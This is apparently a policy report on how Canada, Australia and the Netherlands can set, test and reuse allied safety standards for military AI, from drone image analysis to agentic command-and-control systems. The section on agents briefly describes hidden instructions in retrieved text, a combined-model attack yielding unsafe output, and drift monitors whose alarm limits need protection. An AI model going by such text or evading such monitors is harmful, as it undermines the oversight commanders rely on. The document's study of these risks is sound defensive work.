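# Middle Powers, Allied Interoperability and Safety Standards for Military AI

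## Middle powers, military AI and what counts as a safety standard

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to search drone footage, sort intelligence, steer vehicles, plan supply runs and write staff papers. A few large countries, above all the United States and China, develop most of the leading systems. Many others, including Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, buy such systems or build smaller ones, then deploy their forces alongside a larger ally that uses similar tools. Each of these countries has to decide whether a system is safe enough for its own soldiers and the civilians near them, but may find that the US government, NATO or a supplier has already written the rules and run the tests.

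Writers on international politics use the term "middle power" in different ways. Here it means a state with real diplomatic and military weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI resources. The gap is wide. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), published by the American think tank Brookings, cites an estimate of nearly $286 billion for private AI investment in the United States in 2025, and puts the expected capital spending of five American technology companies above $700 billion for 2026. Canada's programme to expand its domestic computing power comes to about £1.1 billion, according to *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a 2026 commentary by Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern for the British defence think tank RUSI.

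A middle power can still field AI quickly as a fast follower, a force that adopts technology soon after a larger ally has developed and fielded it. The RUSI paper argues that models close to the most advanced are good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, except certain military tasks where milliseconds matter. A fast follower can see the leader's safety mistakes before it buys, but by then the leader has usually decided what to test and how.

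### What military AI covers and how it fails

In image analysis, a model trained on labelled photographs searches drone or satellite pictures for vehicles, ships or buildings. It can miss a tank or mistake a tractor for one. Snow, dust, camouflage netting and vehicle types missing from the training photographs make such errors more likely. People can at least check the pictures afterwards and count the mistakes.

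That is much harder with an AI decision-support system, which is software that combines data and proposes assessments, targets or courses of action to a commander. The Maven system that the American company Palantir supplies to NATO is one example. An outdated report about who lives in a house can affect a ranked list of targets, but the officer who reads the list sees only the ranking. People in a hurry also tend to accept a machine's proposal even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. The officer and the software together may therefore reach a wrong decision even when the software meets its specification.

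Autonomous vehicles steer themselves. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without another human decision. Failures in either can have physical consequences. A supply truck may run into a soldier, or a drone may lose its satellite signal and drift out of its assigned area. A weapon may hit the wrong object, or hit its intended target just after civilians have walked up to it.

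Office tools draft letters, summarise reports and answer questions about regulations. Typical failures are a fluent summary containing an invented fact, or a classified passage ending up on an unsecured server. An invented fact becomes serious when the summary goes into an intelligence briefing, so how a tool is used matters more here than which product it is. Claude, a general-purpose language model made by the American company Anthropic, can do ordinary office work, but *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) reports that US forces relied on it in targeting operations in Iran.

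Diplomats have spent most of their time on weapons. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) focuses instead on mission support software, command and control, cyber detection and intelligence tools, because these carry their own ethical risks even when no machine decides to kill. A middle power is also likely to encounter these systems in large numbers.

### Four meanings of "standard"

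An official who says that a system "meets the standard" may mean any of four things. These meanings differ widely, and this section illustrates them with one example, a small reconnaissance drone whose camera software marks military vehicles on an operator's screen. The figures below are invented.

A principle is a general quality that a system ought to have, such as reliability, one of NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use. For the drone, reliability means that the software should recognise vehicles dependably. That is easy to agree with, but it can't be used to reject a drone, because "dependably" doesn't specify how often the software must succeed, from what height or in what weather.

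A process standard sets the steps that a developer or user must take, but not how well the system must perform. The drone's maker might have to record where its training pictures came from, test the software before release, repeat the tests after each update and keep a log of faults. These steps are useful because they leave records that a buyer can inspect, but a maker can follow all of them and still deliver a drone that misses half the tanks below it.

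A test method specifies how to measure a system's performance. Testers might fly the drone over 200 vehicles of listed types, at 300 and at 1,000 metres, in sun, rain and snow, and count how many military vehicles it marks and how many civilian ones it marks by mistake. The method also has to specify details that can change the result considerably, such as whether to count a half-hidden truck or a mark that appears three seconds late. Specialists call this work TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), which means finding out whether a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. The test produces a percentage for each type of vehicle, but these figures don't yet determine whether the drone is good enough.

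Whether a system passes depends on an acceptance threshold, the measured level of performance or risk at which an authority allows it into service. For example, an army might decide that the drone must mark at least 90% of military vehicles and no more than 2% of civilian ones, and that it fails if it doesn't meet both requirements.

Even a precise threshold suits one use better than another. A drone that exactly meets this one, flown over a battlefield with 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles, would mark 450 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so about 2% of its marks would be wrong. Over a town with 20 military vehicles among 1,000, the same drone with the same test scores would mark 18 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones (2% of 980), so more than half its marks would be wrong. A threshold that an ally chose for armoured warfare may therefore not suit a force that will patrol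 towns.

### Why allies want common rules

Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces to exchange data, use each other's systems and act together. Military planners commonly divide it into technical, procedural and human levels, and AI adds a reason for common rules at each level.

The technical level covers radios, networks, file formats and plugs. Suppose a Dutch drone sends a Canadian headquarters the message "military vehicle, confidence 0.8". The two sides need a common format to read it, and they need to agree on what 0.8 means. If the Dutch software is right eight times in ten when it reports 0.8, but another ally's software is right six times in ten at the same score, a shared map will show both reports as equally certain. Sharing training data increases the risk because, as Ariga warns, one partner's badly kept dataset can corrupt a model that all of them use.

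At the procedural level, allies may differ in who does what, in which order and on whose authority. One force may require a second analyst to confirm each mark before it reaches the shared map, while another adds marks without that check. An officer who knows only the first practice will trust the map too much. Allies can work with different procedures if they know about them, so they have as much reason to disclose their procedures as to align them.

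The human level of interoperability covers language, training and trust. Operators learn how the system they trained on behaves and when to doubt it, and that knowledge may not apply to a partner's version. Joint exercises help. Test evidence that both sides can read also helps, because an officer has little other reason to rely on software that somebody else chose.

Stanley-Lockman writes that forces may be unable to communicate and operate together if they think their partners' systems rest on different legal, ethical or doctrinal assumptions. If some countries also apply higher thresholds to what they develop and contribute, the others may conclude that they are left with more of the risk to life. Insisting on a stricter rule can therefore hurt a small country politically, even if the rule is sound.

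Allies can share a data format and a test method without adopting the same acceptance threshold, and may disagree about whether 90% is enough. In practice, though, the easiest way to be compatible with a large ally is to buy what it uses, and that ally's threshold has already shaped the product.

### The three countries

The Netherlands belongs to NATO and the European Union, both of which write rules for their members. Australia belongs to neither. Its closest ties are through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and through AUKUS, a 2021 pact with the United States and Britain that covers nuclear-powered submarines and advanced technology, including AI. Canada is in NATO and the Five Eyes but not in AUKUS.

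In 2021 Stanley-Lockman sorted allies by how much they had published on responsible military AI, and called Australia's views "articulated", Canada's "emerging" and the Netherlands' "nascent". The ranking measured public documents, which may reveal little about practice inside a ministry. It was also a poor guide to diplomatic ambition, since the Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit on responsible military AI in 2023.

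All three are spending more on defence. NATO members agreed in 2025 to spend 3.5% of gross domestic product (GDP) on core defence by 2035, and a further 1.5% on related areas such as infrastructure protection (CSIS, *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?*, 2026). NATO expects the Netherlands to reach 2.58% in 2026 (Nieuws.nl, *NAVO-uitgaven 2026*, 2026). Canada spends about 2%. Its latest budget raises the share to 2.6%, or C$89 billion, in 2027–28 and holds it there until at least 2030–31, which leaves most of the increase to 3.5% for the last few years before 2035 (Lagassé, *Budgets and Baselines*, 2026).

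Australia plans to spend over A$60 billion on defence in 2026–27. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts that at around 2% of GDP by Australia's usual method and closer to 2.8% by NATO's, so only the NATO figure is comparable with the Dutch and Canadian ones. The Australian Department of Defence's *Albanese Government delivering for Defence and our veterans* (2026) gives a total of A$887 billion for the decade to 2035–36, including A$53 billion in new funding from the 2026 strategy.

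These sums are modest compared with US spending. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, reports NATO estimates for 2026 of about $850 billion for the United States and $634 billion for Canada and all the European allies together. The national totals don't show how much goes to AI, let alone to the test ranges, data and specialists a country needs to check an AI system for itself.

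Arms imports give a rough idea of dependence. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States supplied 89% of Dutch imports of major arms in 2021–25 and 85% of Australian ones. For Canada the share was only 32%, with Spain second at 26%. These figures cover equipment such as aircraft, ships and missiles, but not software. Canada also imported little in that period (0.6% of the world total, against Australia's 2.8%), so a few deliveries can change its percentage substantially. The figures are therefore weak evidence that Canada depends less on American AI than the other two do.

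### Takers or leaders

The literature contains two expectations about middle powers. On one view, they must accept the standards their large ally sets. A supplier whose main customer is the Pentagon will design and test for the Pentagon, and a small order gives it little reason to repeat that work for another buyer. The small ally still has a reason to choose that supplier, because it needs its systems to work with American ones. It becomes more dependent after the purchase because the software keeps changing. Ariga argues that allies who align their AI with American platforms tie themselves to American update cycles, assurance regimes and technical baselines, and may end up fielding systems that never went through the safeguards and legal reviews they publicly support. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy, under which US forces should deploy new frontier models within 30 days of public release,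 leaves allies that follow it less time to check those models.

Ariga draws a comparison with the F-35 fighter, whose foreign operators rely on software, data and logistics that the United States controls. Some Europeans worry that Washington could in effect ground their aircraft by withholding updates. This has not happened, but civilian AI offers firmer evidence that allies can lose access. Brookings recounts that in June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including customers in allied countries, until the government lifted the controls.

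The rival view is that middle powers can lead if they work together. The RUSI paper proposes that Britain and Canada buy together, write shared standards, pool their testing, run joint trials under realistic military conditions, and later admit other allies. A larger joint order gives the buyers more influence over a supplier, and one certificate that several countries accept saves everyone money. The case also rests on expertise, since Canada has strong AI research institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton, and Britain has a government AI Security Institute.

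Middle powers can also exert influence through purchasing conditions. Ariga sees an opportunity in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains for chips and AI, because the United States needs what its partners make. The Netherlands, for example, dominates the supply of advanced chipmaking equipment. Ariga proposes that the partners agree on minimum requirements for testing, audit, documentation and incident reports, and let only systems that meet them compete for contracts. Brookings favours binding, reciprocal public procurement among middle powers for a similar reason, but focuses mainly on civilian industry in Europe, Japan and South Korea.

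Some of the doubts about these proposals come from their own advocates. The RUSI paper concedes that Britain and Canada have often struggled to turn their strengths into working deployments. Its plan would also have Canada rely on British testing expertise, which would spread Canada's dependence across more partners without ending it. Brookings advises against using supply-chain positions to apply pressure, and expects Washington to push back even against a carefully framed joint effort. The "taker" view is strongest for whole platforms and for access to frontier models. It is weaker for decisions that place no burden on the supplier, such as a national rule that a drone may not fly over towns until it passes a further test.

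Distinguishing the four meanings of "standard" narrows much of the disagreement. A country that adopts an ally's test method gives up little and may get results it can compare with the ally's. If it adopts the ally's acceptance threshold, it lets the ally decide how much risk is tolerable. A country that sets its own threshold but takes no measurements of its own has to trust the seller's numbers.

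The following sections therefore assess each route by which a standard can reach a force, from national law to a purchase contract, against the same three questions. The first is whether the country has its own rule, meaning a requirement that it wrote or knowingly adopted and can change without an ally's consent. The second is whether it has its own test evidence, from trials that it ran or at least from results detailed enough for its specialists to check against the conditions its forces will meet. The third is whether it can refuse or delay a system that fails. In the drone's case, this requires an official with the authority to ground it, a contract that allows the delay, and another way to find the vehicles in the meantime.

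## Testing a military AI system, and when an ally's results can be reused

A country that wants its own evidence about a military AI system can run tests itself or study someone else's tests closely enough to judge them. Either way, it has to know what such tests can show. Engineers can often check conventional software against the rules its programmers wrote, but a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples, so testers have to infer from a sample of cases how it will act in others. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, can change after a small change in the input, and depend in complicated ways on the training data. Frequent updates make it even harder to generalise from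 a particular test. A foreign buyer using the department's results has to generalise further than the department does, because the tests were designed for US missions.

### From a stated use to a trial with operators

Testers begin by writing down what the system is for and the conditions it will work in, which engineers call its operational design domain. For the vehicle-marking reconnaissance drone, this would cover flying height, weather, light, terrain, vehicle types and what the operator does once the drone marks a vehicle. *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI, cautions that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its domain or free of errors inside it. A team that buys a civilian robot or vehicle for military use must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions its makers had in mind and those of war, and test how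 far performance drops. For example, software designed to count cars on a motorway would need testing on trucks hidden under nets.

The team also has to set performance targets at this stage. The British rules require it to show, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure, that the system meets them. If the AI replaces an existing method, the old method's performance is a natural benchmark. For example, an army would struggle to justify drone software that finds fewer tanks than an analyst watching the same video.

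The ministry distinguishes three sets of data. The model learns from training data, the developers use test data to decide when it has learned enough, and a separate team uses verification data to check the finished model. The sets must be kept separate. If neighbouring frames from one flight end up in both the training and the verification set, the model can score well by recognising a particular field. The ministry also wants developers to consider over-representing rare objects, so that the model learns to recognise them. That is sensible for training, but the average error rate on such a dataset is not the rate a unit should expect in operation.

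*Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) explains that existing datasets cover bad weather thinly because researchers can't easily control, reproduce or systematically sample it. The paper is about detecting drones rather than vehicles, but the same difficulty applies to both. The researchers rendered 55,187 images of towns in different seasons, with rain, snow and fog of varying severity. Adding these to the training data reduced both missed drones and false alarms in tests on real images. Using synthetic images for testing is riskier than using them for training. A model may react to features of an image that people overlook, so good results in rendered snow may not predict performance in real snow. For this reason, the British rules call for care in validating synthetic data from the AI's perspective.

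Testers next run the model over the verification data and count misses and false marks separately for each condition. They also try inputs that an enemy might have altered, such as a vehicle with a misleading pattern painted on its roof. The US guidebook recommends supplementing physical trials with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software has a given property. These methods cannot prove that a model will recognise every tank, because nobody can write down exactly what a tank looks like in every picture.

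A model that passes its tests can still fail when operators use it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* guidance, updated in January 2026, describes trials under conditions representative of operations, and *JSP 936* requires developers to involve users in testing, including after they retrain a model. One useful trial would show the same crews the same kind of video with and without the software. Testers would count how often a crew corrects a wrong mark and how often it rejects a correct one. Suppose 2% of the software's marks are wrong. Crews who catch half of these errors leave 1% of the marks wrong, while tired crews who catch one in ten leave 1.8% wrong. A test of the model alone would not show this difference.

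### The assurance case, before and after fielding

Test results become useful to a commander when they enter an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the Pentagon's AI office, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, sets out how to build one. The main claim is that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve what its users intend without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers divide this into smaller claims that evidence can support. For the drone, they might claim that the software marks at least 90% of military vehicles in each listed type of weather, that crews notice when the camera ices over, and that nobody can tamper with the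 training pictures undetected.

The work has three phases. In the preparation phase, developers describe the mission and the system, define the claims, and decide what evidence each claim needs and who will review it. They then establish assurance by running assessments, analysing the results, fixing problems and checking the fixes, and they repeat these steps until the reviewers accept the case. In the third phase, which lasts as long as the system is in service, units monitor performance, report incidents and watch for drift, a gradual change in the incoming data or the equipment that makes the original tests less relevant. New vehicle types or an ageing camera can cause drift.

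Kapusta and colleagues' standard covers process and leaves open how much error or risk is acceptable, so Canada could adopt all of it and still set stricter thresholds than the Pentagon. It would be harder for Canada to rely on an American finding that a particular system is "assured". The standard defines a system as assured once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case for it. If those stakeholders are American officers planning American missions, a Canadian commander has not yet accepted that case. The framework also lets developers reuse existing safety and cybersecurity documents to avoid repeating tests. An ally could save money in the same way, but it would have to write its own argument using that evidence.

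Borrowed evidence usually fails in the argument that connects it to the claim. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that claims and evidence can look like assurance when nobody has examined the reasoning that connects them. An accurate report of 300 successful flights in Arizona supports a claim about the Yukon only if somebody can explain why snow, low sun and northern forest make no difference. A buyer also needs to know which American rules the testers followed. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the core testing rules in the Pentagon's route for buying software don't fully include the AI-specific material. The more detailed advice on AI metrics and operating conditions is in supplementary guidance.

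An authority that is normally separate from the testers decides whether to field a system, weighing military need, cost and schedule as well as the test results. It may accept a drone that missed its performance target if the alternative is to send soldiers to look. It also decides when to withdraw a system. Under the British rules, an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

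After an update, a model's earlier test passes may no longer hold, because retraining can improve it in snow and make it worse in the desert. Kapusta and colleagues expect retraining to be a common kind of modification, and call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear. They leave the exact triggers to each system's assurance plan. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar gap in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive calls for review after model updates but doesn't define a "substantial" update or specify how often a model that keeps learning needs a new evaluation. A buyer can set a stricter trigger, such as repeating the snow tests after any change to the trained model, but to apply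 it, the buyer has to learn of each update before it reaches the drones.

### What independent evidence costs

How many trials does a country need? The simplest case is a test without a single failure. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of *n* trials in a row without failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians look for the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

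*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the clean run.

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed to show a rate below 1% from 299 to 473. But if no failures are allowed, a good system can fail the test by bad luck. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the target, has only a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

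Testing costs small buyers more per drone, because the number of trials depends on the rate they want to show, not on how many drones they buy. If each trial cost C$2,000 (an invented price), the 299 trials would cost C$598,000. That is C$299 per drone for an army that buys 2,000 and C$29,900 per drone for an army that buys 20.

The buyer may well need more than 299 trials. It has to count misses and false marks separately, because a picture with no military vehicle in it can't show whether the software would have missed one. If it wants the same assurance for snow, rain and clear weather, it needs 299 trials in each. Video frames from one flight are poor substitutes for independent trials, because they show much the same scene and a model that gets one right will probably get the others right. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is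 the number of frames per flight and *r* measures how similar results within a flight are, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 30 flights of ten frames each and *r* = 0.5, the 300 frames are worth about 55 independent trials. A run with no failures then bounds the failure rate at roughly 5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give.

A country that retests after every update pays much of the cost of testing again each time. Reusing an ally's results is therefore very attractive, but it can be sound only under certain conditions, which a simple example shows.

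### The same drone in more snow

The figures in this example are invented. A supplier's drone software for marking vehicles makes errors on 1% of vehicles in clear conditions and 12% in snow. The supplier ran 10% of its trials in snow, so the overall error rate was 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.1%. A Canadian unit that expects snow on 60% of its flights would have an error rate of 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 12% = 7.6% with the same software. If Canada accepts no more than 5%, the software passes on the supplier's results but fails in the conditions the unit expects, even though the supplier reported those results accurately.

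Results broken down by condition give the Canadians options besides rejecting the drone. The overall error rate is 1% plus 11 percentage points times the share of flights in snow, so it stays below 5% if less than about 36% of flights are in snow. They could accept the drone for summer and keep another method for winter.

Real snow results are less certain than this, because a few trials leave a wide margin of error. Suppose the supplier ran 300 trials, only 30 of them in snow, and saw no errors. The 95% upper bound on the overall error rate would be just under 1%, but the bound for snow alone would be about 9.5%. If four of the 30 snow trials had gone wrong, which is close to what a true error rate of 12% would produce, the usual 95% interval would run from about 4% to 31%. Bringing the upper bound for snow below 1% would take 299 snow trials with no errors. If only a tenth of the supplier's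 trials were in snow, that would require 2,990 trials in total, most of them in weather that is no longer a concern. It would be far cheaper for the Canadians to run snow trials during their own winter, and they would need only 269 more if the supplier's 30 error-free snow trials met their standards.

Research on vehicle detection shows that a system that works in one setting can perform worse in another. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), some of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, report in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* that changes in environment, road layout, vehicle type, lighting and camera angle all degrade detectors. Training with AI-generated pictures of the new setting closed part of the gap, raising a standard detection score by 4 to 23% over training on the original setting alone. Mokayed (2023), in *Nordic Vehicle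 Dataset (NVD)*, collected drone images of vehicles under varying snow cover because a lack of data was holding back work on heavy snow. *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that later studies tried many kinds of detector on these images and had trouble with changing weather and terrain. Infrared cameras help at night but don't remove the problem. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes substantial differences both within and between infrared drone datasets.

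These are academic detectors, and a military product may do better or worse. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives an account of a fielded system, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The models also performed poorly with Ukrainian snow. The review doesn't explain how success was measured, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but a drop of that size would change any decision to buy.

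### What a buyer must receive

The Canadians could recalculate the error rate only because they had results for each condition. Such results have to include the number of trials and errors in each condition and the rules for counting them.

They also need to know where, when and with which camera the pictures were taken, who labelled them, and whether any of the same scenes appeared in training. Pictures labelled "snow" might show only a light dusting on a test range in Utah. The British rules require a record of provenance from collection until the AI takes the data in, so a supplier that follows such rules should have this information.

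The model version identifies the product that was tested. It should include settings such as the confidence level at which the software draws a mark. Lowering that level produces fewer misses and more false marks, so two drones with the same trained model can have quite different error rates. The package should also include the operator procedure, because it affects the error rates of the whole system. If American crews had a second analyst confirm every mark and Canadian crews won't, the American results for the whole system are too optimistic for Canada.

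Finally, the buyer needs a list of known failures, including those that happened outside the formal trials. Statistical tests provide little information about rare events such as ice on the lens, and a frank paragraph from the engineers describing the problem may be enough to prevent an accident. The UK Ministry of Defence requires every model meant for real-world use to come with the information others need to reuse it, including assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. Before British forces use foreign AI or data, a responsible senior officer must be satisfied that these meet British policy, even if a partner has already approved them.

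Governments and companies have strong reasons to withhold these items. Results by condition would show an enemy when to move its tanks. Test pictures may reveal what a classified camera can see, or where a reconnaissance aircraft has been. A company may regard its training data and list of failures as trade secrets, particularly if the buyer also deals with its competitors. The company may also have no right to share results from a test that another government paid for. Even a willing ally may therefore send only a summary with one overall percentage, which is the hardest result to apply to another country's use of the system.

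Where security or intellectual property prevents full access, the British rules call for another way to gain sufficient understanding. One option is a blind test. The Canadians prepare 299 snow scenes that the supplier has never seen, a trusted laboratory runs the software on them, and the Canadians count the errors. The test doesn't show the Canadians the inside of the model or give the supplier the scenes, so the supplier can't train on them before the next test. NATO's test centres might host such work, and a purchase contract can oblige the supplier to take part. The buyer learns the error rate for its own conditions, but it has to pay for the scenes and trust the laboratory.

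### Common protocols and the fear of exposing weaknesses

Allies could share test results more easily if they tested in the same way from the start. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose international validation protocols for AI-powered weapons, with benchmarks for behaviour, thresholds for performance when conditions change, and records of failures that appear only after deployment. A voluntary consortium of states would keep revising the protocols, since a fixed treaty would soon be out of date. Each government would test with its own staff, so, they argue, states could agree on standards without disclosing sensitive details about their weapons.

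The obvious objection is that testing programmes reveal weaknesses. An enemy can learn from a published list of test conditions what the testers thought of, and therefore what they may have overlooked. A published threshold shows how much error the users tolerate, and an enemy who knows a system's limits in detail can stay just inside them. Richard and colleagues warn of this danger in monitoring software that raises an alarm when an AI system's behaviour changes, writing that the limits that trigger the alarm need protection "from being learned". Suppliers might also tune their products to the particular scenes in a public test.

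How much a shared test standard reveals to an enemy depends on what the allies publish. Every army already knows that snow and camouflage confuse image software, so requiring testers to include both reveals little. Publishing that a particular drone misses 12% of vehicles in snow would reveal a great deal. Allies can agree openly on counting rules, report formats and a minimum list of conditions, while each keeps its test scenes and results secret. Keeping the scenes secret also stops suppliers from training their systems specifically to pass the test.

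Secrecy also creates extra work, though, and most of it falls on small countries. If every government keeps its results to itself, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands still have to run all 299 trials for each condition they care about. A common protocol would save them the work of designing the tests, and would make a supplier's refusal to report snow results separately look odd. They would save much more work only if a smaller group of allies also exchanged results. Simmons-Edler and colleagues don't fully resolve this tension. They suggest that the consortium could coordinate audits and verify compliance, but it is hard to see how auditors could do either without seeing some of what each government wants to protect. A middle power seems better off when allies use open methods and share results within a small group, provided it belongs to that group.

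### Agents that change after the test

The systems discussed so far stay the same until somebody updates them, but agentic systems can change without an update. They pursue a goal over many steps, choosing information sources and software tools as they go, keeping memories between sessions and handing tasks to other agents. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched a programme called Agent Network to have such agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and the department promised rigorous testing.

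Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence existing testing methods can justify for AI agents in command and control, the work of directing forces. They screened 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 distinct testing practices. The practices covered eight subjects, including robustness, security and human-machine teaming, at three stages, from component tests to monitoring after deployment. They worked out what each method assumes about the system being tested, and also interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions and judged that all eight hold less well for agents.

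| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class. | Agents put together new actions from their tools, and similar-looking actions can have very different consequences. |
| Known inputs | They can specify the inputs when designing the test. | Agents choose their own sources, and retrieved text may contain hidden instructions. |
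| Fixed connections | The tools and platforms in service match those in the test. | New tools and subagents can join after certification. |
| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. | Each step shapes the next, so small differences build up. |
| Current evidence | Results hold until somebody declares a change. | Accumulated memory changes behaviour under the same version number. |
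| Stable objective | The goal stays fixed from test design through execution. | Agents reorder priorities, and an observer may not be able to tell adaptation from misunderstanding. |
| Predictable combination | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole. | Agents exchange free text, and outputs that are valid separately can conflict. |
| Effective supervision | A person understands the system and has time to stop it. | Agents work fast and change over time, and approval becomes routine. |

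The 299-trial calculation also relies on several of these assumptions. It requires independent trials of one unchanging system. An agent that remembers earlier trials violates both conditions, and resetting its memory before each run means testing a system that no unit will use. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent maintains the picture of ships and aircraft around a naval task group from one watch to the next. The relieving officer inherits the agent's earlier inferences mixed in with actual observations. No rule prompts a retest, because the configuration records haven't changed.

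Combining systems adds a separate risk. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which attackers obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which had complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attackers chose the combination, so the figure doesn't predict how often a military system would fail, but it does show that passing separate tests doesn't establish that two systems are safe together. For a middle power, the relevant scenario is a coalition headquarters whose software agent merges the outputs of several national agents. When another country connects its system, it brings its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority, and the certified list of components is immediately out of date. A Dutch assurance case for a Dutch agent doesn't cover the new combination, and the Dutch government may have had no say in the change.

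The study relies on reasoning about the nature of agents and contains few measurements. Its evidence on military practice comes mostly from public documents, so secret programmes may already have solved some of the problems. It did not include tests of an agent in a command post, and many of the remedies it surveys are untried there. However, the main weakness it identifies in repeat trials of agents with memory hardly needs a field experiment, because it follows from how the standard statistics work.

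The remedies cover seven of the eight assumptions and leave out human supervision, which would require studies of operators. A force has to replace broad claims that an agent is safe with narrower ones. It might claim that the agent is acceptable for one advisory role, that software checks high-consequence actions against written rules before the agent carries them out, and that results vary within known limits when testers repeat the same task many times. To detect change during service, the operators could keep a frozen copy of the certified agent, feed it a sample of live inputs and compare its answers with those of the agent in use. A large enough difference would reopen the approval even if nobody had installed an update.

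An ally that wants to reuse test results for an agent therefore needs more than it would for the drone. The results must come with a list of the agent's tools and the other agents it connects to, the contents of its memory at the start of each run, the number of repeated runs and the spread of their results. They also need an expiry date, and the receiving country needs an official who can take the agent out of service when that date passes.

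## What Canada, Australia and the Netherlands require of their own forces

Officials can take a failing system out of service only if national rules give them the authority. The defence ministries of Australia, Canada and the Netherlands have all published documents on AI that commit them to lawful and responsible use. Only the Australian document consists of requirements that already apply. The Canadian and Dutch documents are strategies, and much of their content lists rules and tools that officials plan to write later. The firmest duty the three countries share is the much older one to review the legality of every new weapon, including those they buy, which binds them as parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

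### Australia: an accountable officer at every stage

The Australian government's general AI policy exempts defence and the intelligence agencies. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), published in March 2026 despite its copyright date, covers most of what that policy leaves out. It applies to the department, the armed forces and the agency acquiring nuclear-powered submarines, from early research until a system is retired. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, follows a separate framework.

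The policy requires any use of AI to comply with Australian and international law and to follow five principles, which cover accountability, effects on people, explainability, reliability and security, and the reduction of unintended bias and harm. The department must also control risks in proportion to their possible consequences, using measures such as testing, training and reviews after incidents. A chatbot that drafts letters would therefore need lighter checks than software that proposes targets.

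None of these obligations includes a test method or an acceptance threshold. The reliability principle comes closest because it requires a system to perform reliably "against well-defined use cases", but it does not specify how reliable the system must be or who should measure its reliability.

The policy is much more specific about individual responsibility. Every AI capability needs an Accountable Officer, an identifiable defence official who is accountable for it at its current stage of the life cycle. The officer may change when a system moves from purchase into service. Before handing over to a successor, the officer must document, accept and communicate the system's risks, limits and controls, including the control model (how operators supervise the system and intervene). The handover must also be on record. Officers can delegate tasks but remain accountable, and nobody can transfer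 accountability to a machine.

Suppose the vehicle-marking drone makes errors on 2% of vehicles over grassland and 9% in blowing dust (both figures are invented). The officer in charge of the purchase must record the weakness in dust and tell the officer who takes the drone into service. If a patrol later mistakes a farm truck for a military one in a dust storm, investigators can find out who knew about the weakness and who accepted it. But when deciding whether to accept the drone, the second officer has no figure to compare with the 9%, so one officer might accept it and another might reject a drone with an error rate of 5%.

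A duty to accept risks implies that an officer may decline to accept them, but the policy doesn't explicitly give officers the power to stop a system or explain what happens when a successor refuses the handover. An officer who wants to ground the drone would have to rely on ordinary military authority and the support of superiors, who may have promised the system to a commander.

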